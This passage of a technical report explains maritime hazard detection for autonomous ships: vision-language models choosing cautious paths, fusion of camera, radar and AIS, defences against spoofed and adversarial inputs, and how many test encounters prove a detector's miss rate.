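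However, false flags are rarely independent. A harbour with unusual cranes or a long stretch of glitter can keep the score high for minutes. If the same 1% consists of ten-minute episodes, 100 hours contain six of them, and smoothing removes none. The crew would then get six false warnings for each real one, which is far fewer than 3,600, but they might still learn to ignore the monitor. As in tracking, smoothing also delays every warning and can discard brief events, and it cannot recover a scene that the monitor never flags.

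### Vision-language models for hazards that depend on meaning

Some objects call for caution because of what they mean. A diver-down flag on a buoy indicates that people may be underwater nearby, but a segmentation network treats it as a small obstacle to pass. Vision-language models are trained on huge collections of text and images, so they may recognise such a flag without marine training. Christensen and colleagues tested whether these models could choose a cautious action to follow after an alert until a human operator takes over.

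The system first finds the water in a single camera image and draws at most 15 short, straight, numbered paths that stay clear of everything else. The model selects one of these paths or outputs a command to hold position. The vessel also holds position if the model's output is unusable. The model therefore cannot steer the vessel at anything the water segmentation has recognised as an obstacle, but it could still choose a path over a swimmer whom the segmentation labelled as water.

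The test used 40 harbour scenes, with 10 each of diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The fires and signs were edited into real images with AI. Another language model compared each written answer with a human description and scored it from 0 to 1. Recognising the hazard counted for half the score, and explaining the danger and proposing a safe action counted for a quarter each.

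| Model | Average score | Time to answer | Distance covered at 10 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 4.5 s | 23 m |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 5.7 s | 29 m |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.83 | 7.1 s | 36 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 15.6 s | 80 m |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.87 | 30 s | 155 m |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.87 | 59 s | 305 m |

A few seconds are therefore enough to get most of the benefit. The ranking of the companies is less certain, because the judge was also a version of GPT-5 and may have scored answers in its own style higher, even though it was not shown which model wrote them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

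The averages hide weak results on the hazards that matter most to a lookout. Among answers about diver flags, 64% were in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 30% for people in the water and 1% for fires. The models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy or background clutter. The edited scenes were also easier, perhaps because flames and signs are conspicuous or because the editing made them so.

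Choosing an action proved harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the possible actions in each scene. The best model, with a majority vote over three answers, chose an action they found acceptable in 27 of the 40 scenes. Always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 20 scenes, and always holding position in 18. With so few scenes, the model's advantage over these simple rules is uncertain.

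In simulations of the ten fire scenes at 1 knot, the model's choices moved the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire in one minute. The results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther away. Keeping course brought the vessel an average of 4.3 metres closer.

The researchers also ran the system five times on a real 5-metre vessel, with a diver flag on a buoy. The vessel followed the chosen path and the operators took over, so the parts work together. But a person triggered each alert, and the model took about 30 seconds to answer. The study used one forward camera in one harbour and did not test darkness, rain or glare. The results support using such a model for a second opinion after an alert in sheltered water, but not to find the hazard.

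### What the ship does after a warning

If the image is good, a ship needs to do little more than give an unknown obstacle a wide berth. The navigation system needs the object's position and size, but it does not need to identify the object if it assumes that its own ship has to keep clear. Ferreira and colleagues advise that the response to an object outside the trained classes should not depend on a better guess from the same network.

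In an unfamiliar scene, the system has to stop assuming that the water is clear wherever it detects nothing in the camera image. On a crewed ship, the display could grey out the affected part of the view so that the officer does not assume it is safe just because no objects are marked there. For a sensor fault, Ferreira and colleagues list two responses, adjusting the sensor or switching to a backup. In fog the backup is usually radar, which can't easily detect kayaks and swimmers, so the ship also has to slow down.

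Slowing down also gives a person time to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on highly automated inland vessels, which indicated that takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. A survey suggests that on conventional merchant ships, reaching the controls and understanding the situation can take minutes. At 10 knots, a ship covers about 100 metres in 20 seconds and more than 900 in three minutes. At 4 knots, it covers about 40 and 370 metres in the same times.

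Stopping can be unsafe because the ship may drift towards the shore, block a channel or confuse another vessel that expects her to hold her course and speed. In the harbour scenes, the raters found holding position acceptable in fewer than half the cases. A fallback therefore has to suit the location, and the operator must be able to override it at once. The draft of IMO's MASS Code that Christensen and colleagues used also requires a system to detect when it has left its operational design domain (ODD).

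A remote operator who supervises several ships has a harder task. In one experiment cited by Christensen and colleagues, operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 affected the takeover's outcome. In Christensen and colleagues' own five runs, all the operators brought the vessel safely to the dock, including three who had never driven a boat. The operators found the model's explanation too long to read while acting, and those who watched the camera view often missed the markers on the map. They asked for the camera view to show the hazard and the vessel's path.

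## Combining learned detectors with radar, AIS and charts

A camera measures bearing well but range badly, while radar measures range well. Sensor fusion combines their reports with AIS reports into one set of tracked objects, so that each boat appears once, with the best available position. It can also track an object that one sensor misses.

Suppose the 10-metre boat from the earlier examples is 1,000 metres away. If the camera's direction is off by 0.1 degree, its position for the boat is off by about 2 metres sideways and 90 metres in range. Liu and colleagues put the range resolution of X-band ship's radar at 1 to 15 metres and its bearing resolution at 0.5 to 1 degree. If the radar's errors equal the coarser values, its position for the boat is off by 17 metres sideways and 15 metres in range. Combining the camera's bearing with the radar's range reduces the errors to about 2 metres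 sideways and 15 metres in range.

### One clock and one coordinate system

The sensors report at different times, so the software first has to adjust their reports to a common time. A ship at 20 knots travels 62 metres in six seconds, so a six-second-old AIS report places it that far behind its true position. The software corrects this by moving the reported position forward along the ship's reported course. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shipboard system that makes this correction once a second, using the time of the video frame as the reference.

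Timing matters most when the ship carrying the sensors turns. If it turns at 1 degree per second and the compass reading is half a second older than the image, every camera bearing is wrong by 0.5 degrees. At 70 pixels per degree, that is 35 pixels, almost the width of the example boat.

The software then converts latitude and longitude from AIS, range and bearing from radar, and pixels from the camera into one coordinate system. This requires the exact position and orientation of each sensor. Liu and colleagues warn that pitching and long-term vibration make this calibration drift. If the radar and camera are 1 degree out of alignment, the radar echo lands 70 pixels from the boat in the image, and the software may show two boats. Some newer methods estimate the misalignment during tracking. A single mismatch could be a matching error, but the same offset on ten ships suggests that the sensors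 are misaligned.

### Matching reports to tracks

The tracking software draws a gate, a region around each track's predicted position, and considers only reports inside it. The prediction usually assumes the object has kept its course and speed. The *NavEYE* software compares position, speed and course using the Mahalanobis distance, introduced earlier for unfamiliar inputs. It discards pairs more than 3 units apart, then chooses from the rest the one-to-one matches with the smallest total distance.

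Liu and colleagues tested NavEYE on 135 minutes of recordings from a ship near Zhoushan, China. The table shows how well the software matched AIS reports to radar tracks, and how often it matched a vessel in the image to the right radar or AIS track.

| Waters | AIS to radar: precision | AIS to radar: recall | Image matched by bearing only | Image matched by bearing and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
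| Open water | 85% | 83% | 76% | 97% |
| Narrow channel | 84% | 87% | 13% | 75% |
| Port or anchorage | 82% | 75% | 18% | 80% |

In a channel, several ships often lie on almost the same bearing, so matching by bearing alone is unreliable. Adding distance, which the software estimates from the vessel's height in the image, helps a great deal, but a quarter of the matches in the channel were still wrong or missing. A wrong match can label a ship in the image with another ship's name and course, and an officer who uses that name to call her by radio will reach the wrong ship. The researchers chose different settings for each type of water, so a system that has to choose its own may do worse.

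Fixed matches are risky when two reports lie close to one prediction. Probabilistic data association avoids the choice by giving each report a share of the correction. If report i lies dᵢ standard deviations from the prediction, its share is

βᵢ = Lᵢ / (b + Σ Lⱼ), where Lᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/2)

The constant b represents the possibility that none of the reports comes from the object. It is larger when the sensor produces many false reports or often misses real objects.

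Suppose the standard deviation is 20 metres, b is 0.2, and two reports arrive, one 10 metres ahead of the prediction and one 30 metres behind it. Their shares are 63% and 23%, leaving 14% for neither. The weighted correction is 0.63 × 10 − 0.23 × 30, which is less than a metre backward. A method that always picks the nearest report would pull the track forward, and if that report came from a wave, the track could follow the wave.

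Two boats side by side can pull each other's tracks together. Joint probabilistic data association reduces this by considering all tracks at once, so that one report can't count fully for two boats. In the *NavEYE* comparison, it found slightly more of the true AIS–radar pairs than the other method (84% against 80%), but its precision was lower (58% against 83%). These figures are for fixed pairs, which the probabilistic method was designed to avoid, so they don't show which method keeps better tracks.

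### Updating the probability that an object exists

Each look at the predicted position also changes the probability that there is an object at all. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that the object exists divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the look = odds before × likelihood ratio

When the sensor reports something, the likelihood ratio is the chance of a report if the object is there, divided by the chance of a report if it isn't. When the sensor reports nothing, the ratio is the chance of no report if the object is there, divided by the chance of no report if it isn't. For example, a camera detector might report a boat in 70% of looks when one is there and in 5% when none is. A report then multiplies the odds that a boat is there by 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, and a look with no report multiplies them by 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32.

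Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries*, give the thresholds of a working system. It runs on milliAmpere 2, an 8.65-metre ferry prototype from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). A new track starts at a probability of 20%. The software confirms it above 90% and deletes it below 10%, and the collision avoidance system reacts only to confirmed tracks. With the example detector, a new track could develop like this:

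| Looks after the first report | Odds | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 20% | Preliminary |
| Report | 3.5 | 78% | Preliminary |
| Report, report | 49 | 98% | Confirmed |
| Report, nothing | 1.1 | 53% | Preliminary |
| Nothing | 0.08 | 7% | Deleted |

The ferry's method, integrated probabilistic data association, combines this update with the weighting of reports described above. It also estimates false reports from their density in the area instead of using a fixed 5%.

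Multiplying the ratios assumes that each look is independent evidence, so persistent glitter can lead the tracker to confirm a boat that isn't there. Lost data can make it miss a real one. During the ferry's trials, the network lost about 40% of the camera images, and the tracker dropped some new tracks because several detections in a row were missing. A lost image is not evidence for or against a boat, so the tracker should leave the odds unchanged instead of counting it as a look that found no boat.

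### How radar and AIS can mislead

Besides clutter from waves, radar can cause tracking errors by merging boats that are close together into one echo. With a bearing resolution of 1 degree, this can happen to two boats side by side when they are less than 17 metres apart at a range of 1,000 metres, or 52 metres apart at 3,000. A camera can separate them. Some small vessels now carry millimetre-wave radar, which also measures height and the speed of approach, but Liu and colleagues describe its range as short.

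AIS adds a name to a track and can reveal ships hidden from the camera and radar, but its reports can stop. *Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking* (2021) describes a test of about 7.5 hours with two radars and AIS, in which some ships' AIS reports had gaps of several minutes or hours. The software could still use radar echoes to track ships without AIS.

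A track can jump when data from one sensor suddenly stops. When Liu and colleagues simulated the loss of AIS in *NavEYE*, switching straight to radar moved the ship's displayed position by 210 metres. Blending the new radar positions with a prediction from the old track cut the jump to 23 metres and the average error during the outage from 144 to 38 metres. The smoother track is more useful for predicting a collision, but it also makes the loss of AIS harder to notice, so the display should show which sensors still support the track.

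False AIS reports are harder to handle than missing ones, because fusion software normally gives more weight to the more accurate source. If AIS has a typical error of 10 metres and radar one of 50, the usual weighting is

AIS weight = 50² / (10² + 50²) = 96%

Combining radar and AIS positions works well when the AIS reports are accurate. In the *NavEYE* tests, weights that changed with range gave a position error of 70 for a single reference ship, compared with 87 for AIS alone and 215 for radar alone (apparently in metres). But if a ship broadcasts a position 500 metres from its true one and the software accepts the match, the fused position is wrong by about 480 metres, even though the radar position was nearly correct.

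A narrow gate would reject such a match, but it would also reject genuine reports when the radar is inaccurate. With the published *NavEYE* settings, the gate accepts a north–south difference of up to about 1.7 kilometres if everything else agrees. A safer design would keep the radar track separate and warn the officer whenever the disagreement is too large for sensor error to explain.

Jamming can affect several inputs together. Interference on the AIS radio channels blocks reports from other ships, while jamming of satellite navigation can remove the ship's own position. The navigation system then cannot plot the ship on the chart or calculate where an AIS target lies relative to it. False satellite signals may cause subtler errors. If they shift two nearby ships' positions by the same 300 metres, the distance between them still looks right on AIS, but both appear in the wrong place on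 the chart. Radar and cameras measure objects relative to the ship without using satellite positions, so comparing their measurements with charted buoys and shorelines can expose the shift.

### Removing what the chart already shows

Near the shore, piers, buoys and moored boats can produce far more reports than the moving traffic. The milliAmpere 2 software therefore deletes every camera detection that falls on land or on the floating docks along the canal in Trondheim. Helgesen and colleagues explain that tracking all the docked boats might make the software too slow to run in real time.

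The same mask can hide a boat that the system needs to detect. If the software ignores everything within 20 metres of a charted buoy to allow for position errors, it also ignores a kayak 15 metres from the buoy. The tracker cannot confirm a motorboat leaving a masked dock until the boat has crossed the edge of the mask and been detected several more times. An error in the ship's own position shifts the whole mask, so a 50-metre error could mask a strip of open water as land.

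Making the map from the ship's own lidar data avoids some chart errors, but Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues point out that such a map can include boats that are stationary during mapping and move later. They use a camera-based network to find vessels and remove them from the map. Their recordings include a kayak and a day cruiser that move close to the dock on a collision course with a ferry prototype, which is the kind of case a mask has to handle correctly.

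Software can also keep a detection near a charted buoy but require more evidence before raising an alarm. It can still react at once if the object moves or if two objects appear where the chart shows one. It should report when a charted buoy is missing, because the buoy may be adrift.

### Sensors often miss the same objects

In the trade article *Machine vision*, Warrelmann (2026), the chief executive of the camera maker SEA.AI, describes machine vision as an "independent layer" of perception. The sensors are independent in the sense that a broken radar doesn't break the camera, but how much protection the second sensor provides depends on whether their misses are also independent.

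Suppose that radar misses 40% of objects in a set of encounters and the camera misses 30%. Multiplying the two gives 12% for encounters that both miss. But suppose that half of the encounters are easy, such as large ships in calm water, and half are hard, such as small boats among waves:

| Encounters | Missed by radar | Missed by camera | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 10% | 10% | 1% |
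| Hard half | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| All | 40% | 30% | 18% |

The joint miss rate is 18%, half as high again as the simple product, although the sensors fail independently within each half. In general,

joint miss rate = radar miss rate × camera miss rate + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two sensors' misses rise and fall together. Here it is 6 percentage points. The two averages alone would allow any joint rate from 0 to 30%, so a maker has to count the encounters in which both sensors failed.

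Adding AIS helps less than you would expect from its average miss rate, because the small boats that return weak radar echoes and fill few pixels are mostly the same ones that carry no AIS. If AIS is missing for 5% of the easy encounters and 95% of the hard ones, its average miss rate is 50%. Multiplying the average miss rates of all three sources gives a joint rate of 6%, but the true rate in this example is about 17%, barely better than without AIS.

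Other causes affect only one sensor. Darkness blinds a daylight camera but doesn't affect radar, and a plastic hull weakens a boat's radar echo but doesn't make the boat harder to film. Fusion helps most in these cases, but it can't help when a large ship hides a small one from every sensor. Autoferry's *Maritime Sensor Fusion Benchmark Dataset*, recorded by NTNU researchers in May 2021, includes several cases of this. In one, a leisure boat overtakes a research vessel at high speed while hidden behind it, and the tracker has to keep predicting the boat's position until it reappears.

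### Accepting any report, or requiring two

The simplest fusion rule reports an object when any sensor detects it, while a stricter one reports it only when two sensors do. To compare them, we assume that radar raises 4 false alarms an hour and the camera raises 6, and we use the miss rates from the previous example.

| Rule | Misses, easy half | Misses, hard half | Misses, all | False alarms per hour |
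|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | 10% | 70% | 40% | 4 |
| Camera only | 10% | 50% | 30% | 6 |
| Either sensor | 1% | 35% | 18% | about 10 |
| Both sensors | 19% | 85% | 52% | 0.3 |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses 85% of the hard encounters, more than either sensor misses alone. The figure of 0.3 assumes that 5% of the camera's false alarms come from wakes or breaking waves that also return a radar echo. If all false alarms were independent, lasted ten seconds and were scattered evenly over 100 patches of sea, the two sensors would agree on a false alarm once in about 750 hours.

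Haley, Thornton and colleagues report that combining several detection algorithms worked far better than using any one alone, because the algorithms' false alarms were uncorrelated. They compared majority voting with a more rigorous method that weighs the strength of each detection and allows for sensors that report nothing. Their system also records detections below each algorithm's own threshold. On a ship, a faint radar echo and a low-scoring camera box might each be too weak to count alone, but if one multiplies the odds that an object is present by 4 and the other by 5, together they multiply those odds by 20.

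If a system accepts an object only when at least two of radar, camera and AIS report it, a kayak without AIS must be detected by both radar and camera. Any rule that requires radar support rejects objects that radar misses, which are the objects for which the camera is most needed.

A probabilistic tracker can unintentionally let missing radar detections override a camera detection. Suppose the camera has raised the probability that a kayak is present to 98%, or odds of 49 to 1. If the tracker is configured with a 90% chance that radar detects a real object on each sweep and a 1% chance of a false detection, each empty sweep multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1. Two empty sweeps reduce the probability to 33%. The error is in the 90% figure, which applies to ships and large boats, while radar may never detect this kayak.

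The remedy is to estimate separately whether each sensor can detect the object. If the software allows a 50% chance that the kayak is invisible to radar, even a long series of empty sweeps can only halve the odds that the kayak is there, and the probability stays at about 96%. *Maritime object tracking from a commercial vessel using radars, electro-optical cameras* (2025) describes a tracker that estimates whether an object is visible to each type of sensor. The researchers applied it to data from two radars and 12 cameras on a large commercial ship off Norway. It kept tracks of objects that one type of sensor temporarily could not detect. Nobody had recorded the objects' true positions, though, so the trial provides no miss rate.

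The same calculation gives a different result for a suspicious AIS report. If AIS places a tanker two miles away in clear weather, radar should almost certainly detect it. The chance that the tanker is invisible to radar might be 1%, so empty sweeps can cut the odds that it is there by a factor of 100. The software can therefore give the tanker report little weight and still keep the kayak.

The system also doesn't have to treat every report alike. A camera track without radar support could appear on the display as unconfirmed and trigger an alarm only if it is close ahead. An autonomous ship could slow down early for such a track, which causes little delay, and turn sharply only if the evidence becomes stronger or the distance shorter.

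### What the ferry trials measured

NTNU's ferry experiments come closest to testing the whole chain, from detection to collision avoidance. *Heterogeneous multi-sensor tracking for an autonomous surface vehicle in a littoral environment* (2022) compares radar, lidar, daylight cameras and thermal cameras, separately and in combination, using the Autoferry recordings of nine scenarios with two target boats in two environments. The researchers conclude that a ship can't rely on a single sensor in both environments because of the problems each one poses. All nine scenarios were recorded on two partly cloudy days, so they don't show whether the combination also works in fog or at night.

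In autumn 2022 the ferry milliAmpere 2 ran a three-week public trial using lidar and radar. That December, Helgesen and colleagues tested whether it could cross the canal using only its eight cameras. They made six crossings in poor light and snow while a 6-metre aluminium boat repeatedly got in the way. The ferry stopped in time on every crossing. Where the article gives the distances, they are roughly 20 to 30 metres.

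On the second crossing, the tracker briefly lost the boat while the ferry was waiting for it, and later a false track caused a short stop. On the third, the boat came out from under a bridge less than 50 metres away, and the ferry set off before the tracker had confirmed it. The ferry still stopped, but it would probably have stayed at the dock if the track had been confirmed in time. The ferry was designed for 3 knots, at which it takes 13 seconds to cover 20 metres, while a vessel at 15 knots would take less than 3 seconds.

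Six crossings are too few to estimate a miss rate, and the cameras operated without radar or lidar to correct their errors. Helgesen and colleagues rate adding these sensors as a high-impact improvement. Larger ferries already use combined systems to advise the crew. DNV's *SIMAROS* describes one such system on the Norwegian ferry *Bastø 6* that shows the navigators camera, radar and AIS data, but gives no performance figures.

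### Fusion as a defence against manipulated inputs

An attacker can mislead a ship by sending false AIS reports or by altering a detector's input so that it reports objects that don't exist. Manipulating several sensors consistently is harder, so combining their data can act as a defence. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested this in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, using recordings from an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth. Their system runs separate detectors on camera, radar and AIS images. It then checks whether other sensors support each contact, whether the positions agree, and whether the size reported by AIS fits the radar echo. Each check raises or lowers the contact's confidence score.

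The table gives the mean squared error of the scores. Zero is ideal, meaning full confidence in real contacts and none in false ones.

| Test | Without cross-checks | With cross-checks | Other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real contacts, no manipulation | 0.17 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Changes spread over the image | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20, image compression |
| Misleading pattern in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20, training on such patterns |
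| 1 false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | not tested |
| 3 false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | not tested |
| 5 false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | not tested |

The cross-checks removed all confidence in a single false contact and in the misleading camera patterns. They were much less effective against three or five false contacts, perhaps because false radar and AIS contacts sometimes lay close enough to support each other. Ordinary image compression worked better against changes spread over the image, but Walter and colleagues warn that it can also erase small, distant objects.

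Walter and colleagues suggest that the system got perfect scores largely because no radar or AIS contact supported the camera patterns it rejected. This should worry a shipowner, because a real kayak can lack the same support. If the kayak's camera score is 0.6 and each of two failed checks subtracts 0.3, its final score is zero, the same as for a fake. The system shows the score to a remote operator and doesn't block the contact, but an operator with many contacts to watch may ignore one with a score of zero.

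The manipulation tests counted only confidence in objects that didn't exist, so a system that gave low confidence to every camera-only contact would have done very well in them. In the test with real contacts, the average error fell but its spread grew from 0.17 to 0.24, which may have happened because the checks raised the scores of well-supported boats and lowered those of others. To measure properly how often the checks make the system miss real boats, a tester would have to run the same system past kayaks and small plastic boats that radar doesn't detect, and count how many it still reports in time.

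## How good a detector must be and how much testing shows it

A tester counting how many kayaks a system reports in time needs to know what "in time" means for the ship, how many misses are tolerable and how many kayaks to test with.

### From a manoeuvre to a requirement

Suppose a ship at 15 knots meets a kayak paddling towards her at 3 knots, so they close at 9.3 metres per second. The tracking software takes 10 seconds to confirm the kayak, the officer takes 30 seconds to find it and decide what to do, and the ship takes 120 seconds to turn clear. The distance shrinks by about 1,480 metres in those 160 seconds, so the system has to detect the kayak at 1,500 metres or more. These times are assumptions, and a shipowner would measure the turning time in sea trials.

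The tolerable miss rate depends on who else is keeping a lookout. Let each of 500 ships have 20 encounters a year in which she will hit a small boat unless somebody acts. That makes 10,000 encounters, and a miss rate of 1% leaves 100 of them unreported. If the officers overlook one in 20 of those boats, nobody on the ship reacts in 5 encounters a year. With nobody on the bridge, all 100 remain, and the miss rate would have to fall to 0.05% to bring the number back to 5. (The boat may still get out of the way, but a requirement should not count on that.)

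The last element is a limit on false alarms, for example one in a four-hour watch. A complete requirement could then read:

> In daylight, with wind up to force 3 and visibility of at least 5 kilometres, the system reports a kayak at 1,500 metres or more in at least 99% of encounters, with no more than one false alarm per four-hour watch.

The maker can check part of this by calculation. A kayak heading for the ship is about 0.6 metres wide, and the paddler rises about 1 metre above the water. At 1,500 metres, a camera with 70 pixels per degree records the kayak and paddler as roughly 2 by 3 pixels, so the ship probably needs a longer lens or a lower speed.

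### Why mAP does not answer the question

Mean average precision (mAP) scores boxes in single images and does not account for range, time or encounters. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives a road traffic example in which a detector finds two of four vehicles. Recall is 50% whether it finds the car right in front and the oncoming truck, or two cars farther down the road. The paper proposes ranking objects by collision risk and calculating recall separately for each rank. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a score that penalises missed objects in zones where a collision is possible and takes detection time into account. Both measures are closer than mAP to what a ship needs, but neither gives a miss rate per encounter.

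The rule for matching boxes, intersection over union (IoU), causes a separate problem at sea. It treats all edges of a box alike, although the bottom edge determines the estimated distance, as Prasad, Dong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* The boat in the earlier range example is 40 pixels wide and 8 high at 1,000 metres. A box that omits its top half and a box that omits its bottom half both have an IoU of 0.5, but the first gives the right distance and the second puts the boat at about 1,050 metres.

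Prasad and colleagues propose a measure that separates the two cases:

score = (share of the true width that the box covers) × (1 − error of the bottom edge / true height)

The box without the top half scores 1, while the box without the bottom half scores 0.5 and fails because they require at least 0.75 for the bottom edge. This measure agreed with their judgement on all ten drawn examples, and IoU agreed on fewer than half. They chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so the results demonstrate the measure but don't test it. In one example, a kayak is in front of a large ship, and a single box around both can hide that the detector missed the kayak.

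BSH's *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* leaves the acceptable thresholds for mAP and IoU to an IMO discussion that has barely started. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), a draft paper for IMO, warns that without agreed benchmarks, certifiers must either decline AI-based navigation equipment or approve it by inconsistent criteria. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee noted the case for performance standards in May 2026 and invited a proposal for a non-mandatory instrument at a future session. Even with an agreed mAP threshold, a shipowner would not know how often a detector misses kayaks at 1,500 metres.

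### ABB's benchmark of two arcminutes

Another way to set the requirement is to match a human lookout's performance. Tervo and Lehtovaara propose this for the engineering company ABB in *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety*. Regulators want automation to be at least as safe as the person it replaces, but people differ, and the same person does worse when tired or unwell. Tervo and Lehtovaara therefore start from the minimum eyesight that the rules require of deck officers and translate it into a resolution of 2 arcminutes, or one thirtieth of a degree. An object 0.58 metres across spans that angle at a distance of 1 kilometre.

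An electronic lookout would have to show that it can detect three kinds of target, measured by their smaller dimension:

- a target that rises 2 arcminutes above the horizon in good visibility;
- a target of more than 2 arcminutes at the limit of visibility, when visibility is reduced;
- a target of 2 arcminutes in front of the horizon in good visibility.

The supporting trial is the zoom-camera test near Helsinki described earlier. It involved two boats and took place between four and six in the morning in clear weather, so it provides no evidence about performance in reduced visibility. Tervo and Lehtovaara do not report how many runs, misses or false alarms there were.

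A tester can measure the benchmark, and it applies to any object. But it does not ensure enough time to act. The kayak in the example, 0.6 metres wide from ahead, spans 2 arcminutes only within about 1,030 metres. At 9.3 metres per second, the ship would have 111 seconds instead of the 160 it needs. The benchmark also does not work for lights, because a person can see a bright lamp that spans far less than 2 arcminutes.

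### Navigators and cameras on Danish ferries

Eyesight limits what a lookout can detect, but a navigator may look at an object long after it becomes visible. The Danish Maritime Authority initiated a comparison of navigators with an electronic lookout to find out whether it could allow a temporarily unattended bridge. *Outlook for Navigation* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports the results from ferries in the northern Øresund and the archipelago south of Funen in the summer of 2018.

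The navigators wore glasses that recorded where they looked. The researchers counted an object as observed when a navigator's gaze rested on it for at least 100 milliseconds. Meanwhile, two colour cameras covered 110 degrees ahead. Later, a network trained to find ships and buoys processed the images. For each object, the researchers subtracted the time of the network's first detection from the time of the navigator's first look.

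On average, the network detected objects 23.9 seconds before the navigator did, with a standard deviation of 41.0 seconds. Its average lead was 30 seconds for ships and 11 for buoys. If the differences follow the normal curve that Blanke and colleagues fitted to them, the navigator was first in about 28% of cases.

We can learn little about misses from this lead, because an object that only the navigator or only the network found has no time difference. A late first look also need not mean late awareness, since a navigator who already knows about a ship from radar or AIS may see no reason to look at it yet.

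The researchers tested the network separately on 111 images. It found all 47 nearby buoys and all 83 nearby ships, but only about a third of the distant buoys. The text gives the detection rate for distant ships as 66%, but the results table lists none missed. The network also reported 40 objects that did not exist. Its mAP was 62.7%, a figure that does not show a navigator that the network found every nearby buoy and ship. Blanke and colleagues call mAP "not very useful" for navigation, because safety depends on detecting every object that may pose a risk.

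Detection became much more likely once an object covered more than about 450 pixels, the area of a 21-by-21-pixel square. Such a square is more than ten times as wide and high as a 2-arcminute target in those cameras. The network would have failed ABB's benchmark by a wide margin, but it usually detected objects before the navigators first looked at them. A maker can therefore use the ferry comparison to claim that a system matches a human lookout, even if the system falls far short of human eyesight.

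### What these comparisons leave out

The full study, *Electronic Outlook* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), describes how a navigator on the ferry *Pernille* watches the headland at Kronborg Castle, which can hide fast ships from sight and radar. The navigator knows from experience that a ship may appear there, so he or she watches before anything is visible and also checks AIS. A test that starts when an object becomes visible does not measure this anticipation.

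The collision regulations require lookouts to listen and make repeated checks. Lookouts also follow radio calls, check whether their own manoeuvre is working, and notice emergencies and pollution. When rain or sun makes watching harder, they use binoculars or adjust how they watch. Blanke and colleagues note that there is a range of acceptable ways to keep a lookout rather than a single correct one. The eye-tracking glasses used in the study worked only in daylight, so the study has no human benchmark for the night. The glasses also could not show which objects on the radar or chart display a navigator was looking at.

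Navigators also have to look away from the sea to check charts and instruments, a limit that eyesight tests don't measure and an electronic lookout doesn't have. In eye-tracking figures presented by Hareide (2018) of the Norwegian navy, navigators looked outside 64.8% of the time, at the electronic chart 24.8% and at the radar 4.4%.

### VTT's specification

Jokela and Kauvo's specification for VTT has 46 requirements, 12 of them about detection. Its ranges come from the radar standard, but in directions other than straight ahead they are reduced to between half and three quarters of the standard's values. The table compares the specification with ABB's proposal and the kayak example.

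| | Kayak example | ABB | VTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Kayak | Anything spanning 2 arcminutes | Shorelines, ships, boats, buoys and channel markers |
| Range | 1,500 m | Depends on size | 3.7 to 20.4 km for vessels and marks |
| Time to act | 160 s | Not stated | Not stated |
| Permitted misses | 1% of encounters | Not stated | 20% of the time |
| Permitted false alarms | 1 per watch | Not stated | Not stated |

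The two published specifications disagree considerably. VTT requires detection of a 10-metre boat, 2 metres high, at 6.3 kilometres. Under ABB's benchmark, a lookout with the minimum eyesight would detect the boat's height only within about 3.4 kilometres. VTT's range is also hard to reconcile with its own camera requirement of 70 pixels per degree, because the boat would be just over 1 pixel high at 6.3 kilometres.

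Jokela and Kauvo conclude from the Harmaja trials that current cameras and software can meet the detection requirements. But the two ships they describe were 19 and 20 kilometres away, slightly short of the required 20.4, and both were far larger than the boats that are hardest to detect. Detecting each ship once also does not show that the system would detect them 80% of the time. Without a limit on false alarms, a maker could reach 80% by lowering the confidence threshold.

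### Why 299 encounters

Once a requirement states a miss rate per encounter, statistics gives the size of the test. Suppose that a detector misses a share p of encounters and that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the tester chooses n so that such a detector would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

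(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and rounding up gives the smallest sufficient number:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this is 298.1, so the test needs 299 encounters. A similar calculation gives the number needed if the tester allows one miss.

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters, no miss allowed | Encounters, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
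| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A crew that stages 12 approaches a day would need 25 days for 299 encounters and 250 days for 2,995.

A detector that only just meets the requirement will usually fail this test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss, and even one with a rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance. The tester must decide before the test how many misses to allow. If a maker could repeat a failed test, a detector that misses 1% would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Retraining resets the count, because the earlier encounters tested a different detector.

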